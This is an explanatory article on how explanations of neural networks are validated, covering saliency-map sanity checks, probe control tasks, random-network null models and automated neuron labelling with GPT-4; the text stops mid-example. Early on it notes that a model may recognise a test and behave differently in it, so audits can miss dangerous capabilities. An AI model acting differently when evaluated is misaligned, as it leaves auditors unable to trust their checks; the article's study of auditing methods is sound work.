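# How explanations of AI models are checked, and what goes wrong when they are accepted unchecked

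## What it means to explain a model, and what a check has to show

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, billions of them in a modern language model. A training procedure sets these numbers by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. Developers design the procedure and gather the data, but they do not specify how the finished network solves its task, and in most cases they do not know.

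Researchers have many tools for explaining a model. Some highlight the parts of an image or text that most influenced an output. Others attach a written label to a piece of the network, draw a diagram of the parts involved in a task, or prompt the model to explain itself. All of them produce explanations that people can read, but a clear explanation can still be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat every such explanation as a hypothesis until someone has validated it, and they criticise researchers in the field for commonly mistaking hypotheses for conclusions.

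Checking explanations matters for AI safety because an auditor who accepts a false one may pass a model that should have failed. Developers now use explanations of a model's internals as evidence when they audit it before release, because behavioural tests are not enough on their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that none exists, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

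### How a language model turns text into activations

Nearly all current language models share a design that engineers call the transformer. It takes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Researchers call such a list a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update for every token's vector and adds it on. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the vector h of token i after layer l is

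h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and f the output of its feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP. Because layers add and do not overwrite, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers have contributed along the way. This running total goes by the name of the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory. The additive form is convenient for research. One can take a single part's contribution out of the sum, or swap it for another, although every later layer then receives a different input.

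The attention part moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a score against that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in these proportions. In the sentence "The bank turned Maria down because she had debts," a head at the token "she" might give "Maria" a share of 0.9 and spread the rest over the other words, so that information about Maria becomes part of the vector for "she". The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list, applies a simple rule to each entry (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's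 vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Separate software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every input once training ends. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes with those weights at one layer for one input, so it changes with the text. Anyone with access to the model can record every activation exactly and repeat the run as often as they like. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) see a paradox in this because researchers know each multiplication completely but still do not understand the system that the multiplications make up.

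Single neurons are often poor units for an explanation because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also work with features. A feature is a unit or direction (a fixed combination of many numbers) in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers propose carries out one task. Calling something a feature or a circuit is therefore already a hypothesis about what it represents or does.

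### Two explanations of one loan model

Suppose a bank trains a small network to decide on loans from three inputs: monthly income, monthly debt payments and address. The bank has a file of 1,000 of the network's decisions. One analyst says the network refuses anyone whose payments exceed 40 percent of income. Another says it refuses anyone who lives north of the river. Every applicant in the file with payments above 40 percent lives north of the river, and everyone else lives south of it. Both explanations match all 1,000 decisions.

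They come apart when somebody changes an input. For an applicant with heavy debts and a southern address, the debt explanation predicts a refusal and the address explanation predicts an approval. Changing a component can also separate them. Say the network contains a neuron that is active only for northern addresses, and the bank's engineers hold it at zero. If the address drives the decisions through this neuron, the refusals should stop. If debt drives them, they should continue. (Continued refusals would not be conclusive, since other neurons might carry the address too.)

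Even if the results favour debt, it is still open how the network applies the rule. It might divide payments by income and compare the result with 0.4, or it might subtract 40 percent of income from payments and check whether anything is left. Decisions can't show which procedure the network uses, because both give the same decision for every applicant who has an income. But the two procedures produce different values inside the network. With payments of 1,000 and an income of 2,000, division gives 0.5 and subtraction gives 200. If both amounts double, the quotient is still 0.5, while the difference becomes 400. Recorded activations could therefore show which procedure the network uses.

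A mechanistic account describes the steps a network carries out, so it predicts what happens when someone changes the network's parts. A post hoc story is an explanation someone gives after seeing the behaviour. It fits what they saw, but nobody has shown that it describes the cause. Post hoc stories can be true. The debt explanation was a post hoc story until the engineers tested it, and its wording did not change afterwards.

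The tests measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values to match, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. The division and subtraction procedures are equally faithful in behaviour, but at most one of them has explanatory faithfulness.

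### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. It has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. These terms come from the philosophy of science.

A model-level explanation covers the network itself but not the software around it, such as the program that picks the next token or the search tools a chatbot can call. But people deal with whole systems, and an account of the network alone may not explain what happens when the surrounding software runs the network in loops or connects several models.

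An explanation is ontic if it refers only to things that exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each event leads to the next, but the explanation is not ontic because the aether does not exist. An explanation that cites a model's "caution module" would fail in the same way if nothing in the network corresponded to one.

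A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" names real things, and "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a general law, but neither gives the steps. A causal-mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion is that heating makes its atoms vibrate harder, so they sit further apart. A correlation is not enough either, since ice cream sales rise on days with shark attacks but neither causes the other.

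The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions, so that some observation could show it to be wrong.

A false explanation can meet all of these conditions, because they only sort explanations by kind. For example, someone may give a precise but mistaken description of what a real attention head does. The definition is also stricter than common usage. Barez and colleagues ask only that an analysis deal with the model's internals and support its causal claims with interventions, and they say the resulting explanations are often incomplete. A chain without gaps is therefore closer to an ideal than to what researchers usually publish.

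### Five claims and the tests that bear on them

A sentence such as "we found where the model handles debt" can mean several things, and researchers and readers easily slide from one to another. For the loan network, five possible claims are:

- Information is present in the model: someone could read the applicant's address off the activations.
- The model uses the information: the address affects the decision.
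- A component carries out a step: this neuron compares payments with income.
- This is the whole mechanism: these six neurons, and nothing else, produce the decision.
- The explanation is useful for a task: it helps an inspector to find unfair refusals.

Researchers usually support a claim of presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information off the activations. High accuracy means little without a comparison. The address will be readable in the early layers of almost any loan network, because the applicant wrote it on the form. The relevant comparison is with a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using the same network with random weights, analysed by the same method, and calls even this a low bar. If the probe does no better on the trained network than on the random one, its accuracy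 is no evidence of what training produced.

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by intervening on its network. In ablation, they remove or neutralise part of the network and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the output changes to match. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying activations from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those activations matter for the difference between the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

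In *Position*, a paper on causal claims, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusals, researchers can conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that this edit has this effect under the conditions they tested. Neither result justifies calling what they found "the refusal mechanism" or expecting the same effect on new kinds of attack.

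Edits need their own control, because a large enough disturbance can change an output regardless of the information it carries. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) therefore subtracts the effect of a matched edit, built the same way but without the information in question, and counts only the difference. When an edit fails this comparison, the verdict is "not established". This does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, which could still reach the output by another route.

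A model can depend on a component that doesn't perform the step attributed to it. If one neuron in the loan network supplies a constant that all later calculations need, removing it will change many decisions, even though the neuron doesn't compare anything. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a role to a component merely because behaviour depends on it, a probe can read information from it, and restoring it repairs the damage. A claim about a role should be tested by predicting unseen cases. Someone who claims that a neuron compares payments with income should be able to predict how active it will be for new applicants, and which decisions will flip when it is set to a chosen value. Even a correct prediction about an edit concerns the edited network, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses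 that a mechanistic claim is about the computation in the unmodified one.

A claim to have found the whole mechanism requires the most from a check, which must rule out both missing parts and rival explanations that fit the same results. Researchers call the second problem identifiability, meaning whether the evidence supports only one explanation or fits several incompatible ones equally well. Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to state their assumptions in print, and in *Position* they list three that a patching study needs. The chosen parts must account for every causal route, the patch must not activate routes that are normally dormant, and the measure of behaviour must reflect the property of interest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a real example of rival explanations, in which two published accounts of the same model each looked valid but contradict each other.

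An ordinary trained network has no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers can't directly check whether an account of it is complete. They can instead test the explanation method on a network with planted ground truth, meaning that they wrote its weights by hand or converted a known program into weights. If the method recovers the mechanism they put there, that is evidence that the method works. Researchers need a further assumption to conclude that it works equally well on a large model with an unknown mechanism, and I expect that assumption to weaken as models grow less like the planted ones.

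A check of usefulness compares an explanation with a simpler method that has the same information. An inspector of the loan network could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address. If this exposes unfair refusals as quickly as a diagram of the network's neurons does, the diagram adds nothing to the task, even if it is accurate. In early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in fair comparisons on realistic tasks. A false explanation can also be useful. The address explanation is false, but a clerk could still use it to forecast refusals as long as the heavily indebted applicants all live north of the river.

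## Heat maps and probes that also explain a random network

A saliency map is a heat map of an image that marks the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's output. The classifier computes a score S for each class, such as "junco" (a small bird). The simplest saliency maps use the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is the rate at which that score changes as a pixel value x changes. For a toy classifier with two pixels, a and b, and the score 3a − 2b, the gradient is 3 for a and −2 for b, so raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03. In a deep network, software computes the gradient by working backwards from the score through the layers, then draws pixels with large gradients as bright spots.

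Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, and researchers have devised many variants. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the layers, which gives a crisp picture. GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters over the image) and marks broad regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

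These maps persuade people because they often highlight the object a person would have pointed to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter has no access to any classifier, yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. A viewer who knows the classifier answered "bird" will easily take the outline of a bird as the reason for that answer.

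### Replacing the network under the map

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests of whether the maps depended on the network at all. In the first, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. After each stage they redrew the map for the same photo and measured its similarity to the original. By the end nothing the network had learned was left, so a map of what it had learned should have changed completely. They repeated this on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

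For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them, so it could only memorise. It got more than 95 percent of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't reflect any real relationship between images and labels. They give the example of a map of a CT scan that stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random.

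The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their maps did not change however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible through many stages, so an analyst who looked only at brightness could not have told the trained network from the randomized one. But the signs of the values, which separate pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random.

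This happens partly because gradient × input is zero wherever the pixel is zero, even if the gradient is pure noise, so a white digit on a black background still shows up in the map. Convolution has a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine results around the pixel were positive. The pattern of positive results is the same throughout a uniform patch but changes at an edge, so the map traces outlines even when the filter's weights are random.

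### Whether the test is fair

Several groups have since argued that a method can fail the first test without being flawed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network will highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on one part of the picture. In one task, each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the untrained ones, about as well as the plain gradient did.

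This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network. But for an ordinary photo of a single object, a random network could produce nearly the same map, so even a correct map is no evidence of what the classifier learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully run version of the test may be too weak for choosing between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the procedure. First, it favours noisy maps. The test counts low similarity as success, and two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity, so a method that drew random specks would get an excellent score. This gives gradient maps an advantage, because they are noisy. Second, the randomisation starts at the output. While the lower layers keep their learned weights, a pixel they do not respond to cannot affect the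 network's output, whatever the upper layers do. In one photo, the surface of a lake was irrelevant both before and after the randomisation, and a faithful map should show that. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer may also leave the output largely unchanged.

Binder and colleagues also ranked the methods by blurring the regions that each map marked as important and measuring how quickly the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, integrated gradients and gradient × input. But the ranking from such a test depends on what replaces the pixels, as Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to the Baseline* when they scored over 15 methods on more than 2,000 images. For a linear model, they proved that gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the best possible methods if zeros replace the pixels,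 while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are among the best if the test adds uniform noise.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomisation test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This reduces the advantage of noisy methods only slightly: the largest gap between methods' similarity scores shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other drops the comparison of maps. It measures the complexity ξ of a map (the entropy of its values) for the trained network and again for a fully random one, and the score is

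(ξ random − ξ trained) / ξ trained

If a map's disorder rises from 2.0 to 2.5 when the network is made random, the score is 0.25. A random network's output is more disordered, so a faithful map of it should be too. Guided backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, the reverse of the 2018 order. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat when the network became random, so all ten methods pass a yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, a map of random values ranked above at least one of the methods.

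The 2018 test is therefore best used to reject a map that barely changes on images where it should, and is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change. Researchers still run it on new tools. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises the layers from both ends, and the structure in its maps disappears once the first layer is random.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a similar doubt, because a probe is itself a trained classifier. If it labels nouns and verbs correctly, the language model may have sorted them, or the probe may have learned the sorting from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much the probe could do alone. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task used. "Cat" might get tag 17, and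 would keep it in every sentence. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 percent accuracy on parts of speech, but also 92.8 percent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, reached 97.2 percent on the real task but only 71.2 percent on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. With its hidden layer cut to 10 units, the first probe still reached 97.2 percent on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared. Accuracy was slightly higher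 on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a control but objects to this control task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best way to solve the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are meaningful.

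Later work has designed controls for the specific shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes still score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

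Barez and colleagues read high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but the model may still never use it. Information from the input can remain readable in the residual stream even when no later layer uses it. A probe can also combine activation values in ways that no later part of the network does. Its accuracy depends only on the activations and the probe, not on what the rest of the model does with those activations.

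### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found statistically significant responses to the task in parts of its brain. The analysis divided the brain into thousands of small cubes and tested each one separately, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty comes out positive even when there is no effect.

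*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave every weight in the network a random value, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and looked for activations that differed between positive and negative reviews. Across the layers, a number of directions correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect these weak correlations to survive that correction. But a simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

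The probe can succeed because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so the average over a sentence retains some trace of which words it contains. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn to associate the trace of "awful" with bad reviews. The information comes from the text and the labels, and the random layers preserve some of it. Unlike the salmon result, this effect is real, so correcting for multiple tests won't remove it, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything. The paper mentions similar artefacts in work on sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as sums of learned features.

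Its remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B null networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe scores 80 percent on the trained network and between 60 and 75 percent on 20 random ones. None of the random networks scores as high, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the random networks had scored 81 percent, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095. The numerator and denominator both include the trained network because, if it were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking and would come first one time in 21.

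With 20 null networks, p can't be lower than 1/21, and with 100 it can't be lower than 1/101, about 0.0099. This limit matters if an analyst tests many layers, because correcting for multiple tests lowers the threshold for significance. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12, which gives a threshold of about 0.0042. An analyst needs at least 239 null networks to reach it.

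The paper applies the test to three published kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the random networks. The gap widened in the later layers, so it remains unclear whether BERT represents sentiment there. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, in a small model called Pythia-160m. This time the experiment randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and about 38 percent after passing through the random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that, which suggests that its layers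 add to the geographic information already in the word vectors.

### Choosing a null model

The coordinate experiment would have given a different result with random word vectors, because each null model removes something different. The table lists the main null models and what to conclude if the analysis does as well on the null as on the original.

| Null model | What it keeps | What an equally good result means |
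|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | The result is no evidence of learning |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | What the model learned about single words | The result is no evidence that the layers add anything |
| Rotated activations | Every distance and angle between activations | The result doesn't depend on particular neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the mix of labels | The probe's flexibility, or chance, is enough to produce the score |
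| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by that point | The result can't by itself explain an ability that came later |

Rotation replaces each number in an activation with a blend of many of the original numbers, without moving the activations relative to each other. A linear probe can undo the blending and score just as well, so this null cannot test a probe. It is useful for testing the claim that single neurons stand for single concepts, because if arbitrary blends get equally convincing labels, the neurons are not special.

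A finding that beats one null can still fail against another. A probe that outperforms shuffled labels has found a real pattern in the activations, but the random BERT could pass that test too. Beating random weights is evidence that training made a difference, though the difference may be small even when the p-value is low. None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the information or that the proposed explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a wider statistical framework around the comparison with random weights.

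### Trust without a check

People who use explanation tools at work often skip even this much. *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study from Microsoft Research, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two popular tools. One fits models that add up a separate curve for each input, and the other, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs. The participants over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A null model would not have solved this problem, because people can misread a faithful chart too.

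Researchers can be misled too. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) began as a study of how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but became an account of how two standard methods failed. The first method reads relations between words off attention maps, which show how much each attention head draws from each token. This assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents that word in deeper layers, but by the middle layers the vectors had drifted far from the original words. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, the maps still looked linguistically structured. The researchers judged this by eye, which is how people normally read these maps.

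In the second method, researchers predict a word's properties, such as "has fur", from its vector in BERT, and treat success as a sign that the vector encodes them. On a list of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ceiling was low because the properties are so sparse that even predicting the list from itself scored only 0.27. Abdelhalim and colleagues then assigned properties to words at random while keeping the list equally sparse, and the predictions scored 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.13. Fully random numbers scored 0.01. So a substantial part of the original score comes from the shape of the data. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but 0.10 is less than half of 0.25.

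They also replaced only the category terms, so that a dog might count as furniture, and left the other properties alone. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning, but most of the properties in that test were still correct, and a small drop would be expected if category terms make up a small part of the list. The result is still damaging for their original question about abstraction, because a method whose score barely changes when every correct category is replaced can't show that the model has learned those categories.

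## Labels for single neurons, written and graded by a language model

A label describes a single neuron, usually in a few words such as "dates" or "colour words". To write one, researchers run many texts through the network and pick out those that produce the neuron's highest activations. A person or a language model then reads these texts and names what they have in common. Researchers say a neuron fires on a word when its activation there is above zero or some other threshold.

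The label is based on a very small part of the neuron's behaviour. If the labeller reads only the top ten texts in a collection of 100,000, it has read 0.01 percent of the collection.

### A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's label can depend on which collection of text the researcher uses. They looked up the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In a set from the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In a set from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a set of novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these collections would have suggested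 a clear label that failed on the other two.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. The sets were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary blend of all the neurons), or random draws. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, 82 percent of the random-direction sets and 14 percent of the random draws. Top sentences did resemble each other, but neurons looked no more meaningful than random directions. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

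Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the arrangement of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. They still found evidence that some directions represent the same concept across collections, and advise researchers to test every label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a mixed collection for this reason, but concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

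### How OpenAI labelled every neuron in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the grading. They labelled all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, with the help of the much larger GPT-4. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

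1. Explain. The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation on every token, and asked for a short description.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 then received the description and new excerpts, without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token.
3. Score. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

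The result, called an auto-interpretability score, is a correlation, so strong activations dominate it. Suppose a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The label has missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fires, but the score is still 0.97.

A second kind of score tests what the neuron does in the network. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, ablation scoring puts the simulated activations in place of the real ones and measures how far the model's output moves. It compares this with the movement when the neuron is stuck at its average value:

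score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.02 and the average activation shifts it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI reported in its web summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had scores of 0.8 or higher, but most of those were "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on a random sample of neurons spread evenly across the layers, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and got an average score of 0.12. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores fall sharply when the model being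 studied is larger.

The labels did better in human ratings than in simulation. Lee and colleagues took neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release and rated GPT-4's labels for them by looking at displays of each neuron's activations. The ratings averaged about 4.4 out of 5, but labels for neurons of this kind scored only 0.23 on average when GPT-3.5 used them to simulate activations. The researchers did the rating themselves, and a weak simulator may have lowered the simulation score. Still, such a gap would be expected if a label that fits the displayed examples seems right to people whether or not it fits the neuron's other activations.

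Part of the problem may be the choice to label neurons. Bills and colleagues also searched for easily labelled directions by alternately writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to raise its score. In layer 10, the directions they found scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But a search that optimises the score will also favour directions that score well because of any flaws in the scoring method.

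### How a poor label gets a good score

Suppose a neuron fires on five of ten texts. The three strongest contain dates, so the labeller calls it a "dates" neuron. The full set looks like this:

| Texts | Neuron | Contains a date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Fires strongly | Yes |
| 4, 5 | Fires weakly | No, a price |
| 6, 7, 8 | Silent | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Silent | No |

On the top three texts, "dates" is right every time. On all ten, it covers six texts, and the neuron fires on only three of them. Precision is the share of texts covered by the label on which the neuron fires, here 3/6 or 0.5. Recall is the share of firing texts that the label covers, here 3/5 or 0.6. Researchers often combine the two as

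F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.55. The top examples hide both mistakes, because they include neither the prices, which cause weak firing, nor the dates on which the neuron stays silent.

OpenAI's scoring sets contained five top-activating texts and five random ones, but five random texts rarely expose a mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

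### Testing 300 of the best labels

Huang and colleagues counted roughly 1,700 labels with scores of at least 0.8, covering the top 0.6 percent of the network's neurons, and sampled 300 of them. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each label covered and put them into sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it.

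Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. A neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. But weak firing can't explain the low precision, which reflects words that the label covers but that don't make the neuron fire at all.

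In the second test, Huang and colleagues changed neurons' activations and checked the effect on the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, times and places. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped the activations of whole groups, from 1 percent of a layer to all of it. They picked the groups by the scores of the relevant labels, by how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant words, or at random.

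On most tasks, the neurons picked by label had about as much effect as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but much worse than neurons picked by selective firing. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way on any task.

OpenAI had said in advance that its labels describe what a neuron responds to, not its downstream effects. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model produce a capital letter or count sentences, and its label would be the same. A failed intervention therefore doesn't show that a label is wrong about what the neuron responds to. But some neurons in the same layers did have a real effect, and someone who used the labels to choose which neurons to edit would usually have done no better than by choosing at random.

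Vague wording also makes a label hard to refute, because a tester must first decide what the label covers. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

### Two checks on the scoring measures

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scoring measures themselves. They showed that 18 measures from 19 studies all have the same form. One list, a, gives the neuron's activation on each input. A second list, c, records whether the labelled concept is present in each input. The score is some function s(a, c), and the measures differ only in the function and in where the two lists come from. For the ten texts above, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

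a = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

c = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)

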